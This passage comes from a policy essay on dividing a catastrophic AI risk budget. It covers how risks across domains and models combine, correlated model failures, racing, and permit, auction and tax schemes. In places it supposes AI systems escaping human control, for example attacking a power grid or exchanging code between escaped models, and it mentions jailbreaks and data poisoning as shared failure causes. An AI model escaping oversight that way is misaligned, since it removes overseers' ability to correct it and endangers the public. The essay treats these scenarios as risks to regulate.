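Suppose a is 1 for biological misuse, 2 for cyber misuse and 5 for autonomy risk. These invented values add up to 8, so the shares are 12.5%, 25% and 62.5%. With a total of 1 in 10,000, the permitted annual risks are 1 in 80,000, 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 16,000.

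The table compares this division with two of the other rules, assuming an initial annual risk of 1% in each domain and the severities from the earlier example. Cost and expected harm are shown relative to their values under equal shares.

| Rule | Biological | Cyber | Autonomy | Cost | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100 | 100 |
| Weighted by severity | 28.6% | 57.1% | 14.3% | 107 | 73 |
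| Least cost | 12.5% | 25% | 62.5% | 97 | 129 |

The cheapest division saves less than 4% compared with equal shares, and it raises expected harm by 29%. The saving is small because every rule requires bringing three risks down from 1% to close to 1 in 10,000, which accounts for most of the cost. If cost instead rose in proportion to 1/r, so that each halving of a risk cost twice as much as the last, the saving would be about 10%.

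### Does the cheapest division reward weak safeguards?

Under the least-cost rule, autonomy risk gets the largest share because it is the hardest to reduce. It may be hard to reduce only because developers have neglected the research. If better methods lowered *a* from 5 to 2.5, its share would drop from 62.5% to about 45%. Developers would therefore keep a more generous limit by neglecting the research than by improving their safeguards.

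This objection is weaker than it sounds, because developers keep nearly all the benefit of better methods. In the example, halving a cuts the cost of controlling autonomy risk by 47%, including the cost of meeting the stricter limit. With a fixed limit, the cut would have been 50%.

False reporting is a bigger problem. Developers know their costs better than a regulator does, and they lose nothing by exaggerating them. If they claimed that a was 10 instead of 5, the share for autonomy risk would rise to 77%. The least-cost rule also treats all catastrophes as equally bad, so it gives the largest share to autonomy risk, even though a catastrophe of that kind may leave no chance to try again.

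A society could meet both objections by setting a ceiling on each domain and keeping a reserve. Suppose the ceiling is 30% of the total and the reserve is 20%, which leaves 80% to divide. The least-cost rule would give autonomy risk 50%, but the ceiling limits it to 30%. That leaves 50% for the other two domains. The rule would then give cyber misuse a third of the total, so the ceiling limits it to 30% as well, and biological misuse gets the remaining 20%.

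On the table's scale, this division has a cost of 103 and an expected harm of 81. It costs 6% more than the cheapest division and cuts expected harm by more than a third, although part of that reduction depends on the reserve staying unused. False reports about cost can no longer raise any domain's share above 30%.

Officials still have to choose the ceilings, which requires the judgments about severity that the least-cost rule avoided. These judgments can be rough, because officials only have to set the maximum share of the total that each domain may use. They don't need an exact ratio between the severity of a pandemic and that of a loss of control. For some uses of AI, the ceiling may be zero. *CENTRY* requires an organisation to check that the law permits the intended use before it sets a risk budget.

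### Trading one risk for another

A developer might want to exceed its limit in one domain and make up for it in another. Ziosi and colleagues point to a principle in conventional risk management that allows this, called "globally at least equivalent". Under it, an organisation may accept a risk if it has reduced risk by at least as much elsewhere.

The principle makes most sense when one decision affects several risks. Suppose closer monitoring of users would reduce the yearly chance of a biological catastrophe by 3 in 100,000, but the stored records would help hackers and raise the yearly chance of a cyber catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. A rule against any increase in cyber risk would forbid the monitoring, even though the monitoring would make a catastrophe less likely overall.

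Trading one risk for another is only as reliable as the estimates of both. A developer might lower its cyber risk by 2 in 100,000, which it can estimate fairly well, to justify an extra 1 in 100,000 of autonomy risk. If the autonomy estimate is ten times too low, the trade adds five times as much risk as it removes. A regulator could therefore let developers accept more of a well-understood, reversible risk in return for less of a poorly understood one, but not the reverse. It could also require the reduction to be several times as large as the increase.

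The budget's unit also affects how much credit a developer could get for preventing attacks. AI that finds software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, so a developer could reasonably ask for such credit. Anterola and colleagues left defensive uses out of their $67.9 billion estimate. If these prevented 75% of the harm from phishing, fraud and common malware, the figure would fall to $30.7 billion. Even if they prevented all of it, more capable attackers would still cause about $18 billion in damage a year. A developer could offset a higher risk of a crippled power grid by preventing enough email fraud if the budget counted dollars, but would get almost no credit for preventing fraud if it counted catastrophes.

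### Harms that cross domains

An AI system that escaped human control might use cyberattacks to shut down a power grid. Cyber analysts and autonomy analysts could both include this scenario in their estimates, or each group could assume the other had covered it.

Suppose the scenario has a probability of 2 in 100,000 per year, and all other cyber catastrophes and all other autonomy catastrophes have a combined probability of 3 in 100,000 for each category. The correct total is 8 in 100,000. If both groups count the scenario, the total comes to 10, and society spends more on safety than its tolerance requires. It is more dangerous if neither group counts it, because the total then comes to 6 and society could exceed its tolerance without knowing it.

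Current methods seem more likely to miss such a scenario. All nine models by Murray and colleagues start with human attackers, from hobbyists to intelligence services, so none includes an AI system that attacks on its own initiative. Autonomy tests in contained environments produce scores for behaviour but no estimates of damage to a power grid.

The domains can also overlap when one kind of harm makes another easier. A cyberattack on a company that makes synthetic DNA could disable the screening that stops customers from ordering dangerous sequences. Touzet and colleagues note that cyberattacks can cascade through connected systems, so a model of one system should account for damage to others.

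Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes each risk as a hazard that leads to an event and then to a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. This sequence helps explain double counting. The attack on the power grid is an autonomy risk if analysts sort scenarios by hazard, and a cyber risk if they sort by event. Analysts can avoid both errors by keeping a single list and agreeing to sort every scenario by the same step.

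Sorting by hazard is useful because it usually identifies who could have prevented the harm. A developer can make its model less likely to escape control but may have no influence over a power company's security.

When scenarios share steps, listing them and adding up their risks can count the same harm more than once. Anterola and colleagues found this problem within cyber misuse, where stealing passwords may be both a crime in itself and the start of a ransomware attack. They added the types of attack as if they were separate, but they recommend using a tree that traces how attacks branch and counts each final outcome once, weighted by its probability. A tree that covered all three domains would count the harm from an autonomous cyberattack once, instead of under both cyber and autonomy.

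Shared safeguards also complicate the search for the cheapest division, which treated each domain's safety costs as separate. Anyone who steals a model can try to remove its protections against every kind of misuse, so better security against theft reduces several risks. Suppose $1 million spent on security would lower each of the three risks by 1 in a million, and the same money spent on screening biology questions would lower biological risk by 2 in a million. An office responsible for the whole budget would choose the security, because it lowers total risk by 3 in a million, but an office responsible only for biological risk would choose the screening.

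## When do the risks of several models add, and when does one model set the total?

Adding up the risks of separate models gives a cautious estimate of their total risk, but the estimate can be many times too high. Two models are about twice as dangerous as one if they would fail for unrelated reasons, but they may be no more dangerous than one if an attacker could use them interchangeably.

### Bounds on the total

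The chance that at least one model causes a catastrophe is never lower than the risk from the most dangerous model, because any catastrophe from that model counts towards the total. It is also never higher than the sum of all the risks, because the sum counts every catastrophe at least once. For n models with risks p₁ to pₙ,

largest p ≤ total ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The total risk equals the largest single model's risk if the other models fail only in years when the most dangerous one does. It equals the sum of the models' risks if no two models ever fail in the same year, and it is very close to that sum if the models fail independently and their risks are small.

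In the example with 40 models, the total risk is therefore between 1 in 100,000, the risk from one model in one domain, and 1.2 in 1,000, the sum of all 120 risks. With the same test results for every model, the total could be anywhere from a tenth of society's tolerance to twelve times its tolerance.

These bounds hold only if analysts estimate each model's risk assuming that all the other models are already in use. If they assess each model as though it were the only one, the total risk can exceed the sum of their estimates. For example, one model might plan an attack well but refuse dangerous questions, while a weaker model answers anything. Neither would help an attacker much by itself, but the two together might. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) think attackers would probably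 gain something from combining models.

### Independent accidents

Accident risks roughly add across models. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, and say that having two such models could double that probability. They think the risk could more than double, because several escaped models might exchange code or amplify one another's harmful behaviour.

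For many accidents, the amount of use matters more than the number of models. Williams and colleagues expect harms such as bad health advice to grow with the number of people exposed. If a new model takes all its users from an equally risky old one, the total accident risk stays the same. A regulator could limit the risk of such accidents per hour of use, much as aviation regulators do per flight hour. A per-hour limit would not work for systems that escape control during training, because every training run is another chance of failure even if the public never uses the model.

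Economists who model AI races make different assumptions about whether autonomy risk adds up across companies. Gan sums the hazard over all companies. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the hazard depends only on how far the more capable of two companies is ahead of safety research, so the company behind adds no danger until it takes the lead.

The views that risks add and that one model sets the total are assumptions rather than findings, and each fits a different account of how control might fail. If the danger comes from abilities that nobody yet knows how to control, the most advanced model accounts for most of the risk. If it comes from chance mistakes in training or oversight, each additional developer adds risk because it could also make one.

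### Attackers can choose their model

Someone who wants help with a biological weapon has no reason to use a well-guarded model if an equally capable one has weak safeguards. The least guarded capable model may therefore account for most of the misuse risk. An old model may not be capable enough to be dangerous, even with no safeguards.

Suppose there are five models. If every attacker used model A, the chance of a biological catastrophe would be 50 in 100,000 per year. If every attacker used any one of the other four, it would be 5 in 100,000. The table shows what happens if attackers always choose the riskiest model.

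| Change | Sum of the five risks, per 100,000 | Actual total, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 50 |
| Halve the risk of the four safer models | 60 | 50 |
| Halve the risk of model A | 45 | 25 |
| Make model A as safe as the others | 25 | 5 |

Tightening safeguards on the four safer models does not reduce the total risk while model A remains available. Once A is as safe as the others, tightening safeguards on any single model does not help either, because attackers can move to one of the remaining four. Reducing the risk further would require all five companies to act together.

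Companies that follow this reasoning are tempted to relax their own safeguards when a competitor's are weak. Williams and colleagues object that attackers may not know which model is the riskiest, or may find it hard to switch, especially from a commercial service to a model they have to run themselves. Suppose 60% of attackers use model A and 40% stay with model B, one of the safer four. The total is then 32 in 100,000. If B's developer lowered its safeguards to A's level, the total would rise to 50. A developer that assumed attackers switch freely would have expected no change.

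Williams and colleagues base these points on reasoning about attackers, not on records of which models attackers have chosen. The argument probably fits biological misuse best, since the few people who attempt it would have good reason to seek the most useful model. It fits cyber misuse less well because, although a skilled group may compare models carefully, many ordinary criminals will use whatever model is at hand. Some of the harm from cyber misuse would therefore grow with the number of poorly guarded models.

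### Models can fail together

A common cause is one fault or event that makes several systems fail together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, lists several possible common causes. Someone could poison training data that all developers use, or find a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that works on every model. A flaw in the Model Context Protocol, a widely adopted standard for connecting AI agents to other software, could expose many products at once. Most companies that build products on AI models keep a second provider as a backup, which protects them if one provider fails but not if both have the same flaw.

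Suppose ten models each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year. The table compares three assumptions about the causes.

| Causes of failure | At least one model fails | All ten fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely separate | 1 in 1,000 | Practically never |
| One tenth of each model's risk is shared | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Entirely shared | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Every row has the same average of one model failure per thousand years of running all ten models at the risk assumed here. A shared cause makes it less likely that any model fails but much more likely that all ten fail at once. Even if only a small part of the risk is shared, a joint failure is a realistic possibility.

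Whether it is better for models to fail together or separately depends on how much damage one failure can do. If a single escaped system could kill everyone, ten separate chances of that are far worse than one shared chance. If people could contain one failure, for instance by using sound models to help shut down the faulty one, they might survive many separate failures but not a joint one.

Under a criterion line with a slope of −1, ten separate failures count the same as one joint failure ten times as large, while a slope of −2 is ten times stricter on the joint failure.

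### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often more than 350 models made the same errors on ordinary tasks. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

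That comparison includes only questions that both models got wrong. For a risk budget, how often models fail on the same question matters more. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas less than one such item would have been expected if their errors were independent.

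Kohli converts the average correlation between two models' errors, 0.39, into an effective number of independent models. The formula for k models with average correlation φ is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

For nine models this gives 2.2. However many models of this kind someone added, the result would never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The pattern is even stronger in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, among AI agents in financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. Their failures coincided when the agents received misleading information.

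Software experiments suggest that some of the correlation comes from the task. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers independently wrote programs to the same missile-defence specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with 48 programs written by AI. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the joint failures involved difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

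Still, when Ron and colleagues took a majority vote among three different programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The programs' errors were therefore strongly dependent, but far from identical.

None of these experiments measured catastrophes. A shared misunderstanding of a sentence does not show that two models would escape human control for the same reason. But models built with similar data and training methods could plausibly share dangerous faults as well as harmless ones, and the results give little support to treating models as independent merely because different companies made them.

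Suppose two models each have a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a dangerous failure, and their failures are as correlated as Kohli's test errors. The chance of at least one failure in a year would be only about 20% lower than if the failures were independent, but the chance of both models failing in the same year would rise from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 26,000.

### What this means for a limit on each model

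The table shows the limit each of 40 models would need to keep the risk in one domain within 1 in 10,000 per year.

| How the risks combine | Limit for each model | Best fit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent accidents add | 1 in 400,000 | Autonomy risk from separate mistakes | Reasoning and model assumptions |
| Attackers choose the riskiest model | 1 in 10,000 | Biological misuse and some cyber misuse | Reasoning about attackers |
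| All models fail together | 1 in 10,000, plus a limit on joint failures | Autonomy risk from shared training methods, and cyberattacks through a shared flaw | Experiments on ordinary errors |

If attackers choose freely among models and gain nothing from combining them, applying the full limit to each model can keep total misuse risk within that limit, regardless of how many models there are. With 40 models, dividing the limit by 40 would make it 40 times stricter than necessary. Independent accident risks add, so allowing each of the 40 models the full limit would permit 40 times the tolerated total.

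A regulator that does not know how the models' risks combine can always keep the total within the tolerance by capping their sum, provided the estimates account for risks from combinations of models. But this could force companies to spend heavily on safeguards that barely reduce misuse risk while a model with weaker safeguards remains available.

### Which model is responsible for a shared risk?

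Suppose two companies each release an equally capable model without safeguards. Attackers need only one, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 per year if either model is available and zero if neither is. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model alone would change nothing, because attackers would use the other one. Measuring each model's risk by the effect of withdrawing it alone therefore gives zero for both, even though together they create a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year.

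The Shapley value, a method from game theory, resolves this by averaging the risk each model adds over every order in which the models could have appeared. Whichever of company A's and company B's models comes first adds the whole 1 in 1,000, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over both orders attributes 1 in 2,000 to each model, and the two parts add up to the total. The earlier calculation that attributed 65% of the extra risk in Gan's model to competition also used the Shapley value, averaging over two orders.

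Courts have dealt with similar cases. Williams and colleagues describe a worker at five companies' asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each company could argue that its precautions would not have saved the worker, because the other mines would have caused the cancer anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable. The Shapley value would, by symmetry, attribute a fifth of the harm to each.

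In the five-model example, all five models can create the first 5 in 100,000 of misuse risk, so each gets one fifth of it. Only model A can create the other 45. The Shapley values are therefore 46 for A and 1 for each of the others. But tightening safeguards on one of the safer models would not reduce the total, so these values are a poor guide to which safeguards to improve first.

It also has the awkward effect of making a company look safer, through no action of its own, when competitors behave badly. If eight more companies released equally capable unguarded models in the two-company example, the total would stay at 1 in 1,000, but each original company's part would fall from a half to a tenth. The values are also hard to calculate. Forty models have about a trillion possible combinations, and an analyst would generally need a risk estimate for each, although simple structures like the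 five-model example allow shortcuts.

Banks and investors often instead use Euler allocation, which attributes risk to each holding according to how much the total would change if that holding grew slightly. If R is the total risk and xᵢ is the size of holding i, that holding contributes xᵢ × ∂R/∂xᵢ. Suppose two independent investments have standard deviations of $3 million and $4 million. Their combined standard deviation is $5 million, the square root of 9 + 16, and the method attributes $1.8 million to the first and $3.2 million to the second. The contributions add up exactly to the total only if total risk changes smoothly with each holding and doubles when every holding doubles.

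*Quantified Risk Budgeting*, a web page that compares methods from several industries, recommends Euler allocation as one part of a risk budget for AI, but notes that the method had significant failures in finance in 2008. Applying it to AI would require a risk measure that meets the method's conditions. Small, independent accident risks that grow in proportion to use come close to meeting them, but then each model's contribution is just its own risk. If attackers always choose the riskiest model, the method attributes all the risk to that model, and it gives no answer when two models tie for riskiest.

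### The unilateralist's curse

So far, this section has assumed that each model's risk stays the same when another developer enters the field. But the number of developers can change which models exist and how carefully companies build them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows how this can happen even if everyone wants what is best for society.

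Their model has N people or organisations, any of which can take some action alone. In AI, the action might be publishing a powerful model for anyone to download, which is hard to undo. Each person or organisation estimates the action's value to society, with a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful and each has a probability p of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

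Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors in developers' estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. Because the most optimistic developer decides for everyone, the chance of wrongly going ahead rises to about 50% with four developers and 82% with ten.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each developer could demand stronger evidence of benefit as the number of developers rises, or that all of them could accept a majority vote. With five developers in this example, a vote would cut the chance of a wrong decision from 58% to 3%. Deferring to national law may only move the problem from developers to countries, because the most optimistic country can then decide for the rest.

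The result depends on developers making independent errors. If they all relied on the same flawed safety test, they would tend to be wrong together. Adding developers would then matter less, but a vote would also be much less useful.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access would probably have opposed the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, argues from this record against following Bostrom and colleagues' advice. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have offset an excessive deference to authority. The objection is also weaker for an irreversible catastrophe, because later successes could not make up for it.

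### Racing

Companies also have selfish reasons to take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety doesn't affect this probability, so one model sets the total risk, but the number of teams still affects how safe that model is.

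Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so a larger μ means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. When e is 0, the team is indifferent to who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Teams have no reason to change their safety level when the gain equals the cost. This gives s = μ/(e × n) and a disaster risk of

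1 − μ/(e × n)

If μ is at least e × n, every team chooses complete safety. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about the consequences of its own carelessness.

More teams can also make the race safer. Suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', and enmity is 0.5. Going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% if μ is 1, but lowers it from 3% to 1.3% if μ is 5. The risk falls when μ is 5 because only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

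The model simplifies by assuming that teams choose their safety level once, that there is no regulator, and that only the first AI matters. Later models with different assumptions mostly agree that more competitors mean more risk. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan keeps the combined hazard at any given speed the same for any number of companies, so the increase comes entirely from their racing harder. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing an industry with a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed.

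A regulator that gave a new developer part of the reserve would also have to re-estimate the risks of existing developers, because they might respond by moving faster.

Competition does not always lead to a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies race when the risk of disaster is low, but a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing because a disaster would end both companies' profits. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that companies may even wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experience. Companies are more likely to race to release products too early when their technologies are more similar, so similarity could increase risk through competition as well as through shared faults.

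*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence about the motive. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. Their unsafe choices reflected their opponent's behaviour and a fear of falling behind, as well as their own attitude to risk. Every race had two participants, so the experiment cannot show what a third competitor would do.

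The models differ on whether competitors should know how capable each other's systems are. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, with two teams and μ and e at 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% whether teams learn only their own capabilities or everyone's. Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion, because the companies in their model can keep adjusting their speed. Secrecy lets a company build a large lead before its rival can respond, which makes it harder for both to hold back. In either case, a regulator would need the information to estimate the total risk, but it could choose whether to share it with competitors.

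## By what rule could shares be given to developers?

A society that caps the total risk from AI has to decide how much of that risk each developer may take. The closest precedent is in climate policy. Since 2005, the European Union has capped the greenhouse gases that heavy industry and power stations may emit, and divided the cap into one-tonne permits. Every year, a company must hand over enough permits to cover its emissions. It may receive them free or buy them, either at auction or from another company.

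Suppose a society allows a 12 in a million chance per year of a biological catastrophe caused by AI, and call each 1 in a million a unit. Three companies want shares of the 12 units. Company A has 60% of all AI use, B has 30% and C has 10%. The regulator's rule for dividing the units must also work for newcomers, companies that split in two, and open-weight models, which a developer publishes for anyone to download and cannot recall.

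| Rule | A newcomer | A company that splits in two | An open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Gets a full share, and all the others shrink | Gains an extra share | Occupies a share as long as its copies are dangerous |
| Use or revenue | Gets nothing until it has customers | Gains nothing | Earns almost no share, because nobody can count its use |
| Past position | Gets nothing | Gains nothing if the regulator traces the old company's record | Occupies a share even if its developer closes |
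| First come, first served | Gets whatever is left | Keeps its share and can apply twice for more | Never gives its share back |
| Auction | Can bid against richer rivals | Gains nothing, unless each bidder has a limit | Needs new permits every year, whether or not its developer can pay |
| Tradable permits | Can buy if somebody will sell | Depends on how the regulator first gave out the permits | Leaves its developer with permits it can never sell |

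### Equal shares and shares by use

Equal shares give A, B and C four units each. If A splits into two companies, each of the four companies gets three units, so the two halves of A hold six between them. The regulator could treat companies with the same owner as one, but that would not help if the halves became independent of each other.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, argue that equal shares would be unfair because they would make a company like OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, cut back its service. Their proposed permits would cap the electricity that companies use to run models, not the risk of catastrophe. The argument is a good one about electricity, because every extra user needs more of it. It is weaker for catastrophic risk, much of which does not depend on how many customers a company has.

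Dividing the 12 units by use gives A 7.2, B 3.6 and C 1.2. Bornstein and Bedi favour a version of this called benchmarking, which the EU adopted for industry in 2013. A steel company's free permits are based on its steel output multiplied by the emissions per tonne at the most efficient plants. For AI risk, the regulator could multiply a company's hours of use by the risk per hour at the safest companies. A company with a higher risk per hour would run short of permits, whatever its size.

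But output has no fixed limit. If AI use doubled, developers would receive 24 units under the benchmark instead of 12, unless the regulator scaled every share down. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's Emissions Trading System* (2020) warns that benchmarks can let industrial emissions rise when production grows, although those emissions stayed fairly stable after 2013. It also finds that benchmarks gave companies significant incentives to save energy, though the European Commission had not measured the effect. In AI, the rule would also encourage companies to win users as fast as possible, because more users now would mean a larger share later.

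### Shares by past position

Another approach, grandfathering, gives each company a fixed fraction of its own past level. Until 2012, the EU allocated emission permits this way, based on past emissions, and gave nearly all of them away free. According to the European Court of Auditors, companies received more permits than they needed every year, especially once the 2008 recession had cut production. The price of permits fell sharply, and many companies could comply for years with permits they had saved. Some also charged their customers for the cost of permits they had received free. *The EU Emission Trading System* (2020), a paper by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, estimates that companies gained more than €25 billion from selling surplus free permits between 2008 and 2015.

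Grandfathering by past risk would also penalise developers for having been careful. Suppose A, B and C carried risks of 8, 8 and 4 units in the baseline year, and the regulator gives each of them 60% of that. B gets 4.8 units and C gets only 2.4, even if C was safer because it had spent more on safeguards. If companies learned the baseline year in advance, they would have a reason to put off safety work until it was over.

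When a company splits, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/331* (2018) bases each part's permits on the past activity of the equipment that part takes over. The regulation originally also provided that the parts together would receive what the whole had received, but the later consolidated text (European Union, 2024) keeps only the first rule. This approach would be harder to apply to an AI company, because both halves could leave with a copy of the same model.

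First come, first served also favours companies already in the field, much as the pesticide risk cup favours approved uses. In AI, it would give companies a reason to release models early to claim units, adding to the pressure to race. The regulator could make shares expire, so that companies had to reapply in competition with newcomers.

Expiry would not work for open-weight models. When a factory closes for good, EU governments stop issuing its permits, and its emissions stop too. If the developer of an open-weight model closes, people can keep running copies of it. If each open-weight release permanently added two units of risk, six releases would fill the limit, and no other model could ever have a share. Bornstein and Bedi mention a deposit that an AI company would get back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set period. A deposit might make developers think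 harder before publishing a model, but keeping the money would not free the model's units for others.

### Auctions and trading

In an auction, the regulator sells the 12 units to the highest bidders and does not have to judge who deserves them. The public also gets money in return for the risk. EU countries received €42 billion from permit auctions between 2012 and June 2019.

Power companies in the EU have had to buy most of their permits since 2013, because they can pass the cost on to customers. Eight countries used an exemption that let them give power companies free permits in return for investment in modernisation. The auditors found that emissions per unit of electricity fell much less in those countries than elsewhere, and that most of the investment went into refurbishing coal plants. Some of the eight already relied heavily on coal, so the free permits may not fully explain the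 difference.

In an auction, an AI company's bid would reflect the profit it expected, not the benefit to society. A rich company might also buy units it didn't need in order to keep rivals out. The regulator could limit how much each company may buy, but a company could get round the limit by splitting into several.

Companies can trade permits regardless of how the regulator first hands them out. Suppose reducing risk by one unit would cost company A $5 million and company B $2 million. If A buys a one-unit permit from B for $3 million, A saves $2 million, B makes $1 million, and the total number of permits stays the same. Trading therefore moves towards the cheapest division of the total. The regulator doesn't need to know any company's costs for this to happen, so companies gain nothing by exaggerating them once the regulator has handed out the permits.

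A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, but the harm from a unit of AI risk may depend on which developer holds it. If attackers always choose the riskiest model, and developers A and B each have a model with five units of biological risk, the actual total is five units, not ten. If B then sells its five units to A and makes its own model safe, A's model may carry ten units, and the actual total doubles. The total is still within the ten units permitted, but before the trade it was five units below that limit.

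EU companies may also save permits for later years. With AI, this could let companies exceed a yearly tolerance. If they used only half of the 12 units each year for five years, they would have 30 units saved, and in the sixth year they could take 42 units of risk, three and a half times the limit. Permits for catastrophic risk should therefore expire at the end of the year.

Auctioning permits that expire seems the best of these rules. It lets new developers obtain shares, and it does not give developers larger shares for having created more risk in the past. Its main weaknesses are that richer developers can outbid others and that open-weight models can still be used after their permits expire.

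### A price instead of a limit

A society could also charge companies for risk and let them decide how much to take. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax when the charge equals the harm. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests such a tax on actions by AI agents that raise the risk to the whole system.

The charge would depend on the damage a catastrophe would do. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. If an AI catastrophe would cost the same, a company would pay $16 million a year for each unit of risk, which is the expected cost of a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe. It would keep taking on risk as long as each additional unit was worth more to it than that. Nobody would know beforehand whether the companies would choose 12 units in total or 50.

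In 1974, the economist Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out when a limit is better than a price. If the regulator knew everything, the two would give the same result, because it could find the price at which companies would choose exactly the right amount. In practice, the regulator is unsure what it costs companies to hold back. With a price, it knows what companies will pay for the last unit but not how many units they will choose. With a limit, it knows the amount but not the cost. Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of a price over a limit can be written as

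σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

Here c is how much the value to the companies of one more unit falls with each unit they already have, and b is how much the harm from one more unit rises with each unit. The variance σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about the companies' costs. A price is better than a limit if c is larger than b, and worse if c is smaller.

Suppose the companies let AI systems do some of their research with little supervision. After r units of this research, one more is worth 20 − r million dollars to them. The 20 is the regulator's estimate, and the true figure is equally likely to be 18 or 22. Here c is 1 and σ² is 4. The regulator can charge $10 million per unit or set a limit of 10 units. The table shows how much worse off society is on average under each option than if the regulator knew the true figure.

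| Harm from one more unit | Loss with the charge | Loss with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Always $10 million | None | $2 million |
| None up to 8 units, then rising by $5 million with each unit | $8.3 million | $0.3 million |

With the charge, the companies do 8 or 12 units, depending on the true figure, while the limit keeps them at 10. If the harm per unit is constant, 8 and 12 are the right amounts. If it rises steeply past 8 units, 12 is far too many, because by then one more unit does $20 million of harm and is worth only $10 million to the companies.

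Whether catastrophic AI risk has such a threshold depends on what the regulator rations. If it rations the probability of catastrophe, every extra one-in-a-million chance adds the same expected harm, so b is zero and Weitzman's argument favours a price. Economists often recommend a price for carbon dioxide for a similar reason. Karp and Traeger, in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, quote a 2018 paper in which Weitzman advises a fixed price because the benefit of cutting another tonne hardly changes within a regulatory period.

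The risk from these activities may well rise sharply past a threshold. Unsupervised AI research, for example, might be fairly safe until people can no longer follow or correct it, and very dangerous after that. Pizer notes in *Climate Change Catastrophes* that catastrophic damage challenges the usual case for a price, because avoiding the catastrophe matters far more than small changes on either side of the threshold. A regulator could reasonably set hard limits on activities that might have a threshold and charge for smaller risks that add up steadily.

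Weitzman also gives practical reasons for choosing a price or a limit. A price works better when many producers have unrelated costs, because it automatically leaves the reductions to those that can make them cheaply. This applies less to frontier AI, which has few developers using similar technology. A limit works better when it is easy to check whether someone has met a standard but hard to measure the exact amount of harm. Weitzman's example is pollution that seeps from open-pit mines. Harm from AI is also hard to measure, which is why developers rely on capability thresholds.

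### Making companies pay for one another's disasters

Liability law makes companies pay for harm after it happens. This hardly works for catastrophes, because no AI company could pay the damages. Lawyers call a company in that position judgment-proof. It has little financial reason to prevent losses beyond its own wealth, and the victims bear those losses.

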